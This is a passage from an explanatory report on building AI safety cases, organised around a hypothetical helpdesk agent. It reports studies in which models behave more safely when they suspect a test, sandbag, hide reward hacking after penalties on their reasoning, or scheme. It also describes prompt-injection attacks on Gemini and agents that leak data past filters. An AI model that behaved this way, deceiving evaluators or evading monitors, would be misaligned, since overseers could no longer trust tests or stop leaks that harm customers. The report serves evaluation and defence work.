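Some models mention that they might be in a test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals in six open models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the signals were poor predictors of which answers did.

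A model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they removed all detected mentions of testing from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points remained between the two settings. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

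Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes dangerous behaviour is mixed. According to the Apollo Research talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that this happened only in some cases, in scenarios designed to tempt the model. By contrast, when researchers added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of eight open models, the answers mostly changed little.

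*SayDo* (2026) reports a correlation between suspicion of a test and safer behavior in models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both suspect a test and act more safely. If it did, tests would understate the agent's unsafe rate by an amount that depends on how often they arouse suspicion. An agent with a true unsafe rate of 39% would act unsafely in 36% of tests if it suspected a fifth of them, and in 27% if it suspected four fifths.

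For the helpdesk company, evaluation awareness makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the two-week red-team exercise would normally catch 80% of unsafe agents, but half of those recognise the exercise and behave well. It then catches only 40%, and a clean result lowers a reviewer's probability that the agent is unsafe from 50% to 39%, rather than to 17%. More testing of the same kind may not help, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

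A model's awareness that it is being tested can also cause failures. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes how some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they think nothing real is at stake. A red-team transcript could therefore show behaviour that would not occur in ordinary use, much like a spurious counterexample. The helpdesk company should still count such a leak, because an attacker can write in an email that the exchange is only a drill.

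Telling the agent that it is in real use may not solve the problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose output contains a marker that responds to signs of an evaluation. A line stating that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a line stating that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect. Either line would also make the test differ from real use, unless the company added it to every real email.

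A better approach is to build tests from real emails and measure whether the agent's AI model can tell the tests apart from real emails. The software that Li and colleagues released makes this possible. A score near 0.5 would greatly reduce the concern. The proof about the mail tool avoids this problem because it holds whatever the language model attempts.

### What would settle the question for one agent

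To find out whether its results carry over, the company can replay every counterexample trace on the release it plans to deploy, enforce the verified steps while the agent runs, and compare the failure rates it predicted from its tests with those it observes in use.

The TraceFix results show the value of enforcing rules in software. Software enforced the rule that two agents may not hold the same lock, and the monitored agents never broke it in 864 runs across two AI models. The order of steps was enforced only by the prompt, and agents departed from it. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its verified steps, so that the monitor could reject a step taken out of order. For the helpdesk agent, the mail tool should refuse to send a message unless a person has approved its exact text. Many designs lack such a safeguard. Dantas and colleagues reviewed a study of 18 agent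 workflows in which 55% failed a rule about human approval.

Enforcement can make an agent less useful. The mediator in the TraceFix experiments had the lowest rate of stuck runs, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. Dantas and colleagues describe a system called Agent-C that enforced rules without making the agent less useful in the tasks its developers tested. It steers the language model towards a permitted tool call while the model is still writing, instead of only blocking forbidden calls. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task-completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

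Enforcement also lets the company compare predicted and observed rates before any data leaks, because the mail tool can log every send it refuses. Suppose the agent tried to send without approval in 30 of 3,000 test runs, or 1%. The company should then expect about 200 refusals in its first 20,000 real emails, though anything from about 135 to 285 would be consistent with the test result, given chance variation in the tests. If the tool logs 600 refusals, the agent tries to skip approval more often than the tests indicated, and the company should find out why before relying on other clean results from the same tests. A figure near 200 would be reassuring about ordinary emails, but not about attackers, who may not have found the agent yet.

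## What repairing a failure proves

When the helpdesk company repairs a leak, it can cite the repair in its safety case. A reviewer may accept that the agent now has one fewer fault, or may take the leak as a sign that the agent has other faults not yet found.

### One fault fewer, or a sign of more

People who measure confidence by counting eliminated doubts lean towards the first reading. So do supporters of exhaustive search, provided the tool has searched the repaired abstract model again, because a pass covers every run of that model, whatever the earlier search found. People who take a statistical or attacker-based view lean the other way, because a system that has leaked was not free of faults, and a tester who got one email through may well do so again.

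A small calculation shows that both readings can be right. Suppose the agent's developers were either careful, leaving one fault on average, or careless, leaving ten, and the reviewer considers the two equally likely. A red team has a 50% chance of finding each fault, and the company repairs perfectly whatever the team finds. If the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events, the reviewer should conclude:

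| Faults found and repaired | Probability that the developers were careless | Expected number of faults left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 53% | 2.87 |
| 3 | 92% | 4.63 |

Before the test, the reviewer expected 5.5 faults. Finding and repairing one should lower that estimate, but by less than finding none would. After three perfect repairs, the reviewer should still expect almost five more faults. Finding faults raises the estimate of how many remain only because it suggests that the developers were careless. A reviewer who already knew that they were careful would expect half a fault to remain, however many the team had found. A failure record is therefore more useful if it includes the cause. A leak caused by one programmer's misunderstanding of the approval flag is a reason to check everything else that programmer wrote.

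### What earlier evidence survives a repair

If the engineer changes the abstract model, every earlier pass applies only to the old version. The engineer has to check all the properties again, including those that never failed, but this takes seconds for a small model. The old counterexample trace is still useful as a test, because the repaired agent should no longer be able to follow it to the end when testers replay it. Passing the new checks does not show that the programmers made the same change in the real code. In TraceFix, some repairs simplified the abstract model while the running agents kept their full retry behaviour.

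Software patches are harder to assess because nobody can rerun a year of use in seconds. The standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Under that rule, a company that changes one line of code can no longer count any of its earlier failure-free runs as evidence. Salako and colleagues partly sympathise with the objection that this is too strict, since a small change rarely ruins reliability. Some regulators require less. The American medical regulator has a simplified approval process for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave safety at least as good as before.

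Some patches preserve more evidence than others. Suppose the company adds to the mail tool an independent check that can only block messages. Every email that makes the new release leak would also have made the old one leak, so the new leak rate cannot be higher, even if nobody knows either rate. A rewritten retry routine does not provide this guarantee, because it may mishandle emails that the old routine handled properly. Salako and colleagues keep a little doubt even about added safety checks, because they can conceivably make a system less safe. For example, the new check might crash the mail tool, and the restart might lose the approval flag.

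Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so results from tests the old network passed do not apply to the new one without a further argument. Robustness proofs for the old network do not apply at all, because they cover only its particular weights. Old adversarial examples and transcripts can still be used as test inputs. The proof about the mail tool still holds, because it does not depend on what the language model does.

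### How many clean runs a repair needs

Suppose the company is 90% sure that its patch removed a fault that would otherwise cause a leak once in 1,000 runs. After n clean runs, the probability that the fault is still there is

0.1 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This falls from 10% to about 4% after 1,000 clean runs, and to about 0.55% after 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the patch did nothing else. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it removed the old fault but added a new one that causes a leak once in 10,000 runs. The company is still 90% sure that the old fault is gone, but only 85% sure that the agent has neither fault.

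| Clean runs | Probability that the old fault remains | Probability that the patch added a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.56% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | Below 0.001% | 2.1% |

After 3,000 clean runs, the agent is about seven times as likely to have a new fault as to have the old one. It would take about 17,600 clean runs to bring the probability of a new fault down to 1%.

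Testers can force a timeout, so the company may not need thousands of runs to check for the old fault. The long series of ordinary runs is mainly for finding any new fault the patch may have added, since nobody knows what would trigger one. If the company tests only for the old fault after a repair, it has tested only the part of the agent it already understood best.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

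The example above needed a guess about how often the new fault would cause a leak. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, avoid such guesses. They take an old system A and a new system B, each with an unknown probability of failing on a given demand, and ask the reviewer only for a level of confidence c that the new one is no worse:

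P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c

The method combines this with the reviewer's beliefs about the old system and uses conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst expected failure rate for the new system after n clean runs. It is meant to cover bug fixes, among other cases.

If the reviewer can say little about the old system, clean runs of the repaired one provide only limited assurance. Suppose the reviewer is 99% sure that the old agent leaked in at most 0.1% of runs, and 90% sure that the repaired one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected leak rate is 11%, because the repair might have made the agent leak in every run. Ten clean runs reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.104%. No number of clean runs will reduce it below 0.1%, because the reviewer hasn't said how likely the old agent was to leak much less often than that, and the repaired agent may be exactly as bad as the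 old one.

Littlewood and colleagues propose, as one remedy, stating a probability that the old system had no faults. A company that has just found a leak cannot do this, but it can still describe its beliefs about the old leak rate in full. In one of their examples, the old failure rate averages about 1 in 1,000, with a wide spread. The table gives the worst-case expected rate for the new system, in failures per million runs. The second column shows the rate a reviewer would get by using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one and applying Bayes' rule.

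| Clean runs of the new system | Old distribution used as the prior | 99% sure the new system is no worse | 90% sure the new system is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 538 | 673 |
| 10,000 | 91 | 160 | 261 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 39 | 135 |
| Limit as runs increase | 0 | 10 | 105 |

The limit is set so that the old system had a 1 − c chance of having a lower failure rate. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a cautious reviewer could set c at 50%, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. In this example, the limit would then be the old system's median failure rate, about 693 failures per million. Salako and colleagues tie c to how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances, so a company that wants a higher c would need a log of its past repairs, including those that made things worse.

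Using the old record as the prior is too optimistic even when everyone is certain that the new system is at least as good. In a similar example with c at 100%, the worst-case rate after 100,000 clean runs is 26 per million, nearly three times what the old record would give. This is because a partial repair can make a fault harder to find. An agent that leaks once in 100 runs would almost certainly leak during the test. If a repair reduces this to once in 27,000 runs, the agent is much better, but it has a fair chance of passing.

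Confidence in the repair also determines how much testing the company must do. With c at 90%, Littlewood and colleagues' method requires 100,000 clean runs to support a failure rate of 114 per million, while a standard formula at 99% confidence requires 40,394. With c at 100%, 100,000 runs support a rate of 26 per million, for which the standard formula requires about 175,000. The comparison is loose because their figure is an expected rate and the standard formula gives an upper bound. If the repair is doubtful, the company can therefore need more testing than if it had ignored the old system and started again.

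### Retraining against known attacks

Researchers have tried to repair neural networks by training them on their own failures for more than a decade. In early versions of adversarial training, they generated a set of adversarial examples for an image classifier, added the correct labels and trained on the result. The classifiers learned to resist those examples but failed against new attacks. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the only version that gave meaningful robustness searches for new attacks throughout training. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim of this method as

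minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ is a change of size at most ε to the input x, and L measures the error against the correct label y. Each training step first looks for the most damaging change and then adjusts the weights to resist it. Even this protects only against the kinds of change that the search covers.

Defences for language models have repeated the early pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* covers three that rely on training with known attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed public benchmark for agents, but a search designed to get past it succeeded 96% of the time. After the researchers trained a model to attack Circuit Breakers, another of the three, every attack in the test succeeded.

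Google DeepMind has used red-team findings much as the helpdesk company would. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore malicious instructions hidden in emails and other material. The team used automated red-teaming to generate thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses in which the model carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker. It then trained the model on these pairs and added reinforcement learning. The team used the email tool in training but held back the calendar tool to test whether the model's resistance would carry over to it.

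The team first tried 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, using five tools that were not in the training data. These had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. It then ran new attacks, adapted to each model, that tried to steal a user's passport number:

| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
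|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training seems to have worked well against Beam Search, which builds attacks from strings of random text. TAP and Actor-Critic write attacks in ordinary language, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, using only 2,160 queries to the model. If the company had stopped testing after the old attacks, it would have recorded a fall from 92% to 18% and, as the team acknowledges, drawn the wrong conclusion. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model, which the team thinks may have made the ordinary-language attacks more effective.

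Leading models have improved a good deal since then. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every combination of attacks in the AI Security Leaderboard. But that test left out adaptive attacks, and it does not show how much of the improvement comes from retraining rather than from filters around the model. A safety case that cites retraining as a repair still needs results from attacks developed against the retrained model.

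### When training hides the failure

Retraining can also make a failure harder to see without making it rarer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, and the share of its reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

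Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details of the run. It was small, had already taken place, and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts, though it comes from a single pair of small runs. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

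On these figures, a repair could badly mislead a company that looks for failures by reading an agent's reasoning. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. A monitor that caught only the openly discussed ones would have recorded 89 at the start and 80 at the end. The company would report a 10% improvement even though the agent was taking more shortcuts.

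Penalising only a model's final answer may still change its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy environments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final answer that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit misleading reasoning if developers use an affected model to start off their training. It adds that Anthropic does not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage to those claims.

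The company should therefore judge a repair to the helpdesk agent by which messages the agent sent outside the company. If it penalises the agent for writing "I will spell out the number so that the filter misses it", the agent may stop writing that sentence in its transcripts but keep sending out customers' account numbers.

### Showing that a whole class of failures is gone

A repair that stops one recorded attack proves little about its variants, so the company has to say which class of failures it claims to have removed. The best evidence is a proof that covers the whole class. For look-alike digits, the mail tool could convert every such character to a plain digit before passing the draft to the classifier. The classifier would then receive the same text whether or not someone had disguised the digits, and would not need retraining. The conversion table is finite, so a program can check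 every entry. The proof covers only the characters in the table, not numbers written as words. Holding every outgoing message for approval would cover all disguises, but staff who have to approve hundreds of messages a day may stop reading them.

Where no proof is possible, the company can hold some variants back from the repair. It has to choose them before the work starts, and the people doing the repair should not see them. If the company has 40 transcripts in which the agent spelled out a number, it might train on 30 and test on the other ten. If all ten attacks now fail, up to 26% of similar attacks could still work, so it would be better to have testers write a few hundred new variants. Even a large held-out set is not enough if it consists of old attacks. Google DeepMind's 1,799 prompts used tools that the training had not covered, yet the model still looked far more secure on them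 than it was.

The company therefore also needs new attacks from people who had no part in the repair. Testers who have not seen the fix are less likely to limit themselves to the cases it was designed for, and can show whether the same weakness turns up in another form. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends instead that human testers know every detail of the defence, because a defence should survive an attacker who understands it. Both kinds of testing are worth doing if the company can pay for two teams. If it can pay for only one, the informed team is probably the better choice for an agent that reads strangers' emails, since a thief can keep probing the repaired agent until he works out its defences. The testers' report should describe the testing as a new campaign against a new release, with its own hours, attempts and stopping rule.

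## Whether failure records can carry a safety case without other evidence

By the end of its repairs, the helpdesk company has a thick file of model-checking passes, clean red-team campaigns and resolved leaks. Nearly all of it comes from attempts to break an agent that already existed. Many safety engineers think such a file leaves out the main reason to believe a system is safe, which is the care its developers took in designing it.

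### Safety through the whole life of a system

Manufacturers test aircraft engines before release, including for bird strikes, but Feakins and colleagues point out that an engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. People who write safety cases for frontier AI tend to argue that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. Feakins and colleagues say that no other safety-critical industry would accept this.

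Developers in those industries start with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They try to eliminate each hazard, make the remaining ones less likely or less severe, and record the risk that is left. A risk owner then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators expect risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions.

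One hazard for the helpdesk agent is that a customer's payment history reaches a stranger. The first question is whether the agent needs payment histories at all. If nearly all emails are about delivery dates, the company could remove the agent's access to payment data, and then no email could trick the agent into revealing it. A red team that spends two weeks attacking the mail tool is unlikely to suggest this, because the access breaks no requirement. Testers check a system against its requirements, and usually nobody asks them whether a safer design was available.

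Feakins and colleagues sketch the same process for a model that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model learns relevant facts from its training data, which are too vast to clean completely. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train it to refuse, then adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that. Feakins and colleagues also want evidence about the developer's organisation, which they think matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

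In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York develop these principles into a general pattern, which they call Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. It covers the whole system, whether the AI inside is a narrow classifier or a frontier model, and scales effort to the risk. For the helpdesk agent, the whole system includes the staff who press the approval button and may be too busy to read what they approve.

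### The reply from people who rely on evaluations

People who build safety cases on evaluations can reply that a language model's refusals come from training rather than part-by-part design, and that its developers find out what the training produced mainly by testing. An engine's designers, by contrast, know what each blade is for and can calculate the load that would break it. A safety case for a language model therefore has to rely more on behavioural evidence than one for an engine does.

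The critics Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) accept part of this. They acknowledge in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI can exceed the bounds of established assurance methods, which were made for specific contexts. Their evidence about development is also often test results. As an example of risk reduction, they cite a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used deliberative alignment to cut scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Those percentages describe behaviour in tests, so like any other clean result, they are open to doubt if the model recognises that it is being tested.

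The reply does not apply to decisions that limit what a model can do regardless of how it behaves. If the agent has no access to payment histories, it cannot leak them, even if it behaves well only in tests. A company that can gather only a few more pieces of evidence should favour those that would still count if the model were trying to look safe.

*Safety Cases* (2024), which shaped much of the work that Feakins and colleagues criticise, rates kinds of argument on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would apply to very powerful AI. No kind of argument gets the top rating on all three.

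### Objections to safety cases as such

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He says that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. The company would probably go ahead even if they found none, and would want the case to make it look good. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments, and outsiders with no stake in the company would review it.

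Greenblatt also gives the main counterargument, which is that evidence will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. Under a safety case, a lack of evidence counts against the company, but readers of a risk report may take it to mean that nobody has shown any danger. He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases and carry on. He suggests that a risk report could include a safety case and criticism of it.

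This is close to an older proposal by Haddon-Cave, made after the Nimrod accident. He recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" because they had produced "paper safety" at the expense of actual safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development.

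A risk report would suit records of failures better than clean results. Readers can understand a transcript of a leak with little comment, but a clean red-team report needs an argument about how strong the search was, whatever the document is called.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that if evaluations exist only to support a safety case, a developer can stop testing as soon as one argument succeeds. The developer could show either that the model lacks dangerous abilities without its safeguards or that the model refuses dangerous requests with them. They want developers to test the model both with and without safeguards and report both sets of results.

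A comparison of four older models used multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry to measure knowledge and 39 dangerous requests to measure refusals. GPT-4o complied with about half of the requests, and the other three with 10 to 15%. None scored above about 75% on the chemistry questions. A developer who considered scores of up to 80% harmless could therefore have declared GPT-4o safe without discovering how weak its refusals were, and a more capable successor with the same weakness would be dangerous.

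Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading of safety cases, because safety engineers keep evaluating a system until it goes out of service. They admit that Bowen and colleagues may have got the idea from the AI literature. The advice is sound for the helpdesk agent, whoever is right about the tradition. The company should also run its tests with the approval hold switched off, to learn how much would leak if the hold failed.

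### Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case that rested heavily on evaluations. Its claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
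2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The second step relies on testing the model on tasks that a schemer would need to do. A clean result here means the model fails the task.

Outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and for stating its argument unusually clearly. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. One reason for these verdicts was that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance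 in a test.

The first step had bigger problems. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill. The reviewers found no case studies or formal threat modelling to support this, and offered two counterexamples in which the damage required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, an erroneous software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

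The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two, because Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could answer that its case covers only deliberate, covert harm. But they show that a single accepted change can do great damage, so a schemer with permission to make such changes might not need to hide for long.

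Barrett and colleagues also list gaps in the case. DeepMind did not define severe harm or make clear whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It limited the case to internal deployment without specifying which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model, or for what. The case also included no argument about when it would stop being valid, even though it relied on the model lacking some abilities that DeepMind was working to improve.

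The reviewers judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They also used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, helped create, and another method might have found fewer faults. Still, better test results would not have filled most of these gaps. For example, even if Gemini had failed every stealth task completely, nobody would have known whether severe harm requires stealth.

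The review includes no complete safety case for a frontier model. Barrett and colleagues describe the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as the closest work to their own.

### When every premise has to hold

DeepMind did not state how confident it was in its top claim. Putting a number on such confidence shows how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose a claim needs n premises, and a reviewer has confidence cᵢ in each. If the premises are independent, the confidence that all of them hold is

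c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

In the worst case the doubts never overlap, and the confidence is only

1 − [(1 − c₁) + (1 − c₂) + … + (1 − cₙ)]

or zero if the doubts add up to more than 100%. Ten premises at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if they are independent, and 50% at worst. The helpdesk case could easily have ten: the abstract model is complete, the formal property is correctly worded, the red team was capable, its monitor worked, and so on.

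*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works backward from the confidence wanted in a claim to the confidence needed in each component. For a fragment of a cybersecurity case with only seven components, 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. According to the paper, this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgments about future events, and harder still for a whole case.

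They also examined the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The claim holds only if the developer detects a new kind of attack within a day, revises the safety case within five days and takes the system offline within one more day. Multiplying the estimated probabilities of these steps (48%, 81% and 56%) gives about 22%, and the worst case is zero.

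Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that shows why the remaining doubt matters. If P is the probability that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

R = P × R_ok + (1 − P) × R_not-ok

where R_ok is the risk if the argument is correct and R_not-ok is the risk if it is not. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of an argument that the yearly probability of a disaster is 10⁻⁷, and thinks it could be 10⁻³ if the argument is wrong. The overall figure is then about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than the one in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the argument. More test runs would not help unless they reduced that doubt.

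Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the product and the worst-case sum for any argument. They no longer do, because both results keep falling as an argument grows, whatever its structure. Their new method chooses the formula according to how the premises relate to each other. In their example, confidence in three premises is 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Relationship between the premises | Combined confidence |
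|---|---|
| All must hold, and the doubts never overlap | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| All must hold, and each is more likely if the earlier ones do | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | 85% |
| They address the same doubts, and the doubts overlap completely | 90% |
| They address the same doubts independently | 99.7% |

The same three confidence levels can give an overall confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the premises are related. A reviewer should therefore spend at least as much time on that relationship as on the confidence in each premise.

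### When either of two lines of evidence would be enough

The last row of the table appears to favor collecting different kinds of evidence for the same claim. Engineers call an argument built this way multi-legged. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing leaves a doubt of 5%, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, leaves a doubt of 10%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. At worst it is 5%, because the analysis might miss everything the tests missed.

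They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by the reviewer's confidence that the two lines of evidence are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. But a second line of sound evidence should not make a claim less credible. If the only worry is that the lines overlap, the reviewer can assume the worst case, in which the second line adds nothing and the doubt stays at 5%. The overall doubt is then 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 1%.

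Multiplying doubts can also count the same confidence twice. Suppose a reviewer was 90% sure of the claim before seeing any evidence. The tests raise this to 95%, while the analysis on its own would have left it at 90%. The analysis contributed nothing, so the doubt should stay at 5%, but multiplying the two doubts (5% and 10%) gives 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby ask reviewers to check first how well each item of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. That check would expose a worthless analysis, but some double counting remains if the analysis is merely weak.

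For the helpdesk agent, the two lines of evidence might be a proof about the mail tool and a red-team campaign with no recorded violations. Although the methods are very different, both depend on the company's requirement. Suppose the requirement says that a person must approve each message, when it should say that a person must approve the exact text. The proof succeeds under the flawed requirement. During the red-team exercise, the agent adds a payment history to an approved draft and sends it, and the scoring program records no violation because somebody had approved the message. The company now has two clean results, and nobody has noticed the leak recorded in the transcript.

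Suppose a reviewer has 5% doubt about the proof and 10% doubt about the red-team campaign, and 4 percentage points of each come from the chance that the requirement is wrong. If the requirement is right, the remaining doubts are about 1% and 6%, which multiply to about 0.06%. The combined doubt is therefore about 4.1%, eight times the 0.5% that the reviewer would get by treating the two doubts as independent. A larger red team scored by the same rule would not bring the combined doubt below 4%.

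Bloomfield and Rushby model a similar dependence in software testing, where engineers derive both the program and the test oracle from one specification. The oracle decides whether a test has passed. In their illustrative figures, it is 95% likely to be correct if the specification is correct, and only 2% likely if it is not. They propose assessing the specification before testing begins. The helpdesk company could also ask a data protection lawyer who has not seen the formal requirement to read a sample of the transcripts and mark anything that should not have left the company.

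### Counterexamples to confidence calculations

Calculations like these have a poor record. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods and found ways to make them produce implausible results. They concluded that such methods needed further validation before being recommended for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

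In one example, a claim has 19 premises at 99% confidence and one at 10%. Their average is about 95%, although the weak premise could make the whole argument fail. In another, two premises at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger premise into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. With a third method, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%.

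Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method avoids these results because they calculate nothing until reviewers have accepted every premise as true and dealt with every defeater. A premise at 10% would never reach the calculation. They call the splitting example contrived, since an argument usually divides naturally into parts. A better answer is that their formula already weights each part by its share of the risk. If the strong premise covers half of the risk, each of its ten pieces covers a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%.

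Even a weighted average can overstate confidence in a safety claim. Suppose the reviewer is 95% sure that no data can leak through the mail tool and 50% sure that none can leak through the log files. If each route accounts for half of the risk, the weighted average is 72.5%. That is how likely the agent is to withstand an attempt on a route picked at random, but a thief will pick the weaker route. The company claims that neither route leaks, and the reviewer's confidence in that claim should be 47.5% if the two are independent.

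The rule that reviewers must first accept each premise as true also leaves much to judgment. Reviewers would reject a premise they considered 10% likely to be true, but they might accept one they considered 80% likely. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where to spend more effort. Verbal judgments are not clearly safer. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that people involved in planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently.

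### Software that may be perfect

One way to combine evidence avoids much of the trouble with independence and suits agents well. It goes back to the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail at most one in 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

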